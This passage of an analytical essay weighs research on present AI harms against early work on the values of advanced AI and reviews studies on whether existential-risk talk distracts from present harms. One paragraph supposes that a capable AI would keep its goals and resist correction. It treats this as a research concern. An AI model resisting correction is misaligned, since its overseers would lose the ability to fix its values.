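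### Present harms first, or early work on values?

One view is that present harms should come first. People are already losing jobs, loans and liberty because of faulty systems, and researchers understand these harms well enough to act on them. If the worst off have the strongest claim to help, that is a reason to work on social justice whatever future AI may do. On this view, 1% of papers on ultimate values might be enough, or even too much.

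A common argument for this view is that nobody can yet do useful work on advanced AI. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That comparison becomes less convincing as AI becomes more capable. The argument about the worst off doesn't depend on timing in this way, but it doesn't always favour focusing on present harms, because a powerful AI with badly chosen values could hurt the same people most.

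Others hold that choices about the values of advanced AI may be hard to reverse. An AI with almost any goal would have a reason to keep it, because changing the goal would make the AI less likely to achieve it. A very capable AI might therefore resist correction, so developers would have to get its values right beforehand. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh have pointed out that decisions about technology can also limit later ones even if no machine resists.

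Price (2024) adds in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. The obvious objection is that this reasoning could rule out almost anything if someone imagines a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' probability estimates for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

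That supports taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't favor any particular kind of research. If engineers could ensure that people can always change an AI's values, the first choice of values would matter less. Someone who accepts Price's principle could therefore want more papers on keeping AI correctable, but not on what it should ultimately value. Supporters of early work on values need to argue that correction may fail, or that people may not want to correct values that suit those in power.

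Prunkl and Whittlestone reject the division into near-term and long-term work. They replace it with four dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree. Two invented papers show the difference:

| Dimension | A loan program that could deepen inequality for generations | The values of a superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of the AI | Current | Far more advanced |
| Time of the impacts | Now and far into the future | Far into the future |
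| Certainty | Well understood now, less so later | Speculative |
| Extremity | Large | Possibly extreme |

The loan paper concerns near-term technology and its long-term effects. A codebook with only two labels, near-term and long-term, would force coders to ignore either the technology or the effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this usual division has led researchers to neglect questions in between, such as how AI could change parts of society over five to ten years. They give no count to support this, so their claim needs the same evidence as any other claim of neglect.

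Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge some tension between working on the most extreme problems and working on the most certain ones. Even with better categories, a funder with money for one project has to choose between them.

### Does talk of future AI distract from present harms?

More papers on the values of advanced AI would take up researchers' time, and discussing advanced AI might also draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might have this effect, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar charge. These are opinions about a factual question, so they need testing.

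Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge down into four claims about discussion of existential risk (which they take to mean the risk of human extinction):

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
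- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Against the last claim, they note that California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported".

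They also cite evidence that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. This evidence rules out a collapse in interest or funding, but not a smaller loss. If grants for work on present harms rose from $10 million to $12 million, but would have reached $15 million without the talk of existential risk, that talk would have cost the field $3 million even though its funding grew.

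Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction could occur. For example, developers worried about bias might spend their time cleaning training data, which could do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. This affiliation is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but not to dismiss it.

### What the experiments found

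*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives distract the public from those harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

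The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate risks | Change in earlier study | Adjusted p | Change in Study 3 | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | below 0.01 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | 0.37 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
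| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | 0.051 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-values allow for the many hypotheses the team tested. Only one of the six changes is a fall, and it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. That study's unadjusted p-value for impact (0.45) implies a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large fall is unlikely there but a small one is possible. The article's text makes a weaker claim than its title, reporting no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the findings by treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

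Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy or policy organisations, also find that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and mental health problems. They report that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action. This makes it less likely that such campaigns have drawn public attention away from present harms, but these findings, too, are about the public.

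### From attitudes to money and papers

If surveys show that voters still worry about bias and job losses after reading about extinction, politicians still have a reason to act on those problems. Talk of future AI therefore seems unlikely to harm present work by making the public lose interest.

The answers are much weaker evidence about research funding. A participant can rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10, but a foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both. Even if its staff became more worried about every risk, they could move $2 million from work on biased software to work on advanced AI. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to setting a budget because only one outcome can come first. But the test of distraction in their article uses the ratings.

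The participants were also not the people who allocate research money or choose conference papers. Reading five headlines in one survey is a weak substitute for years of debate among colleagues. A researcher may also change topic because of a job offer while still having the same worries. Finding out whether work on advanced AI takes resources from work on present harms would require tracking grants, jobs and papers.
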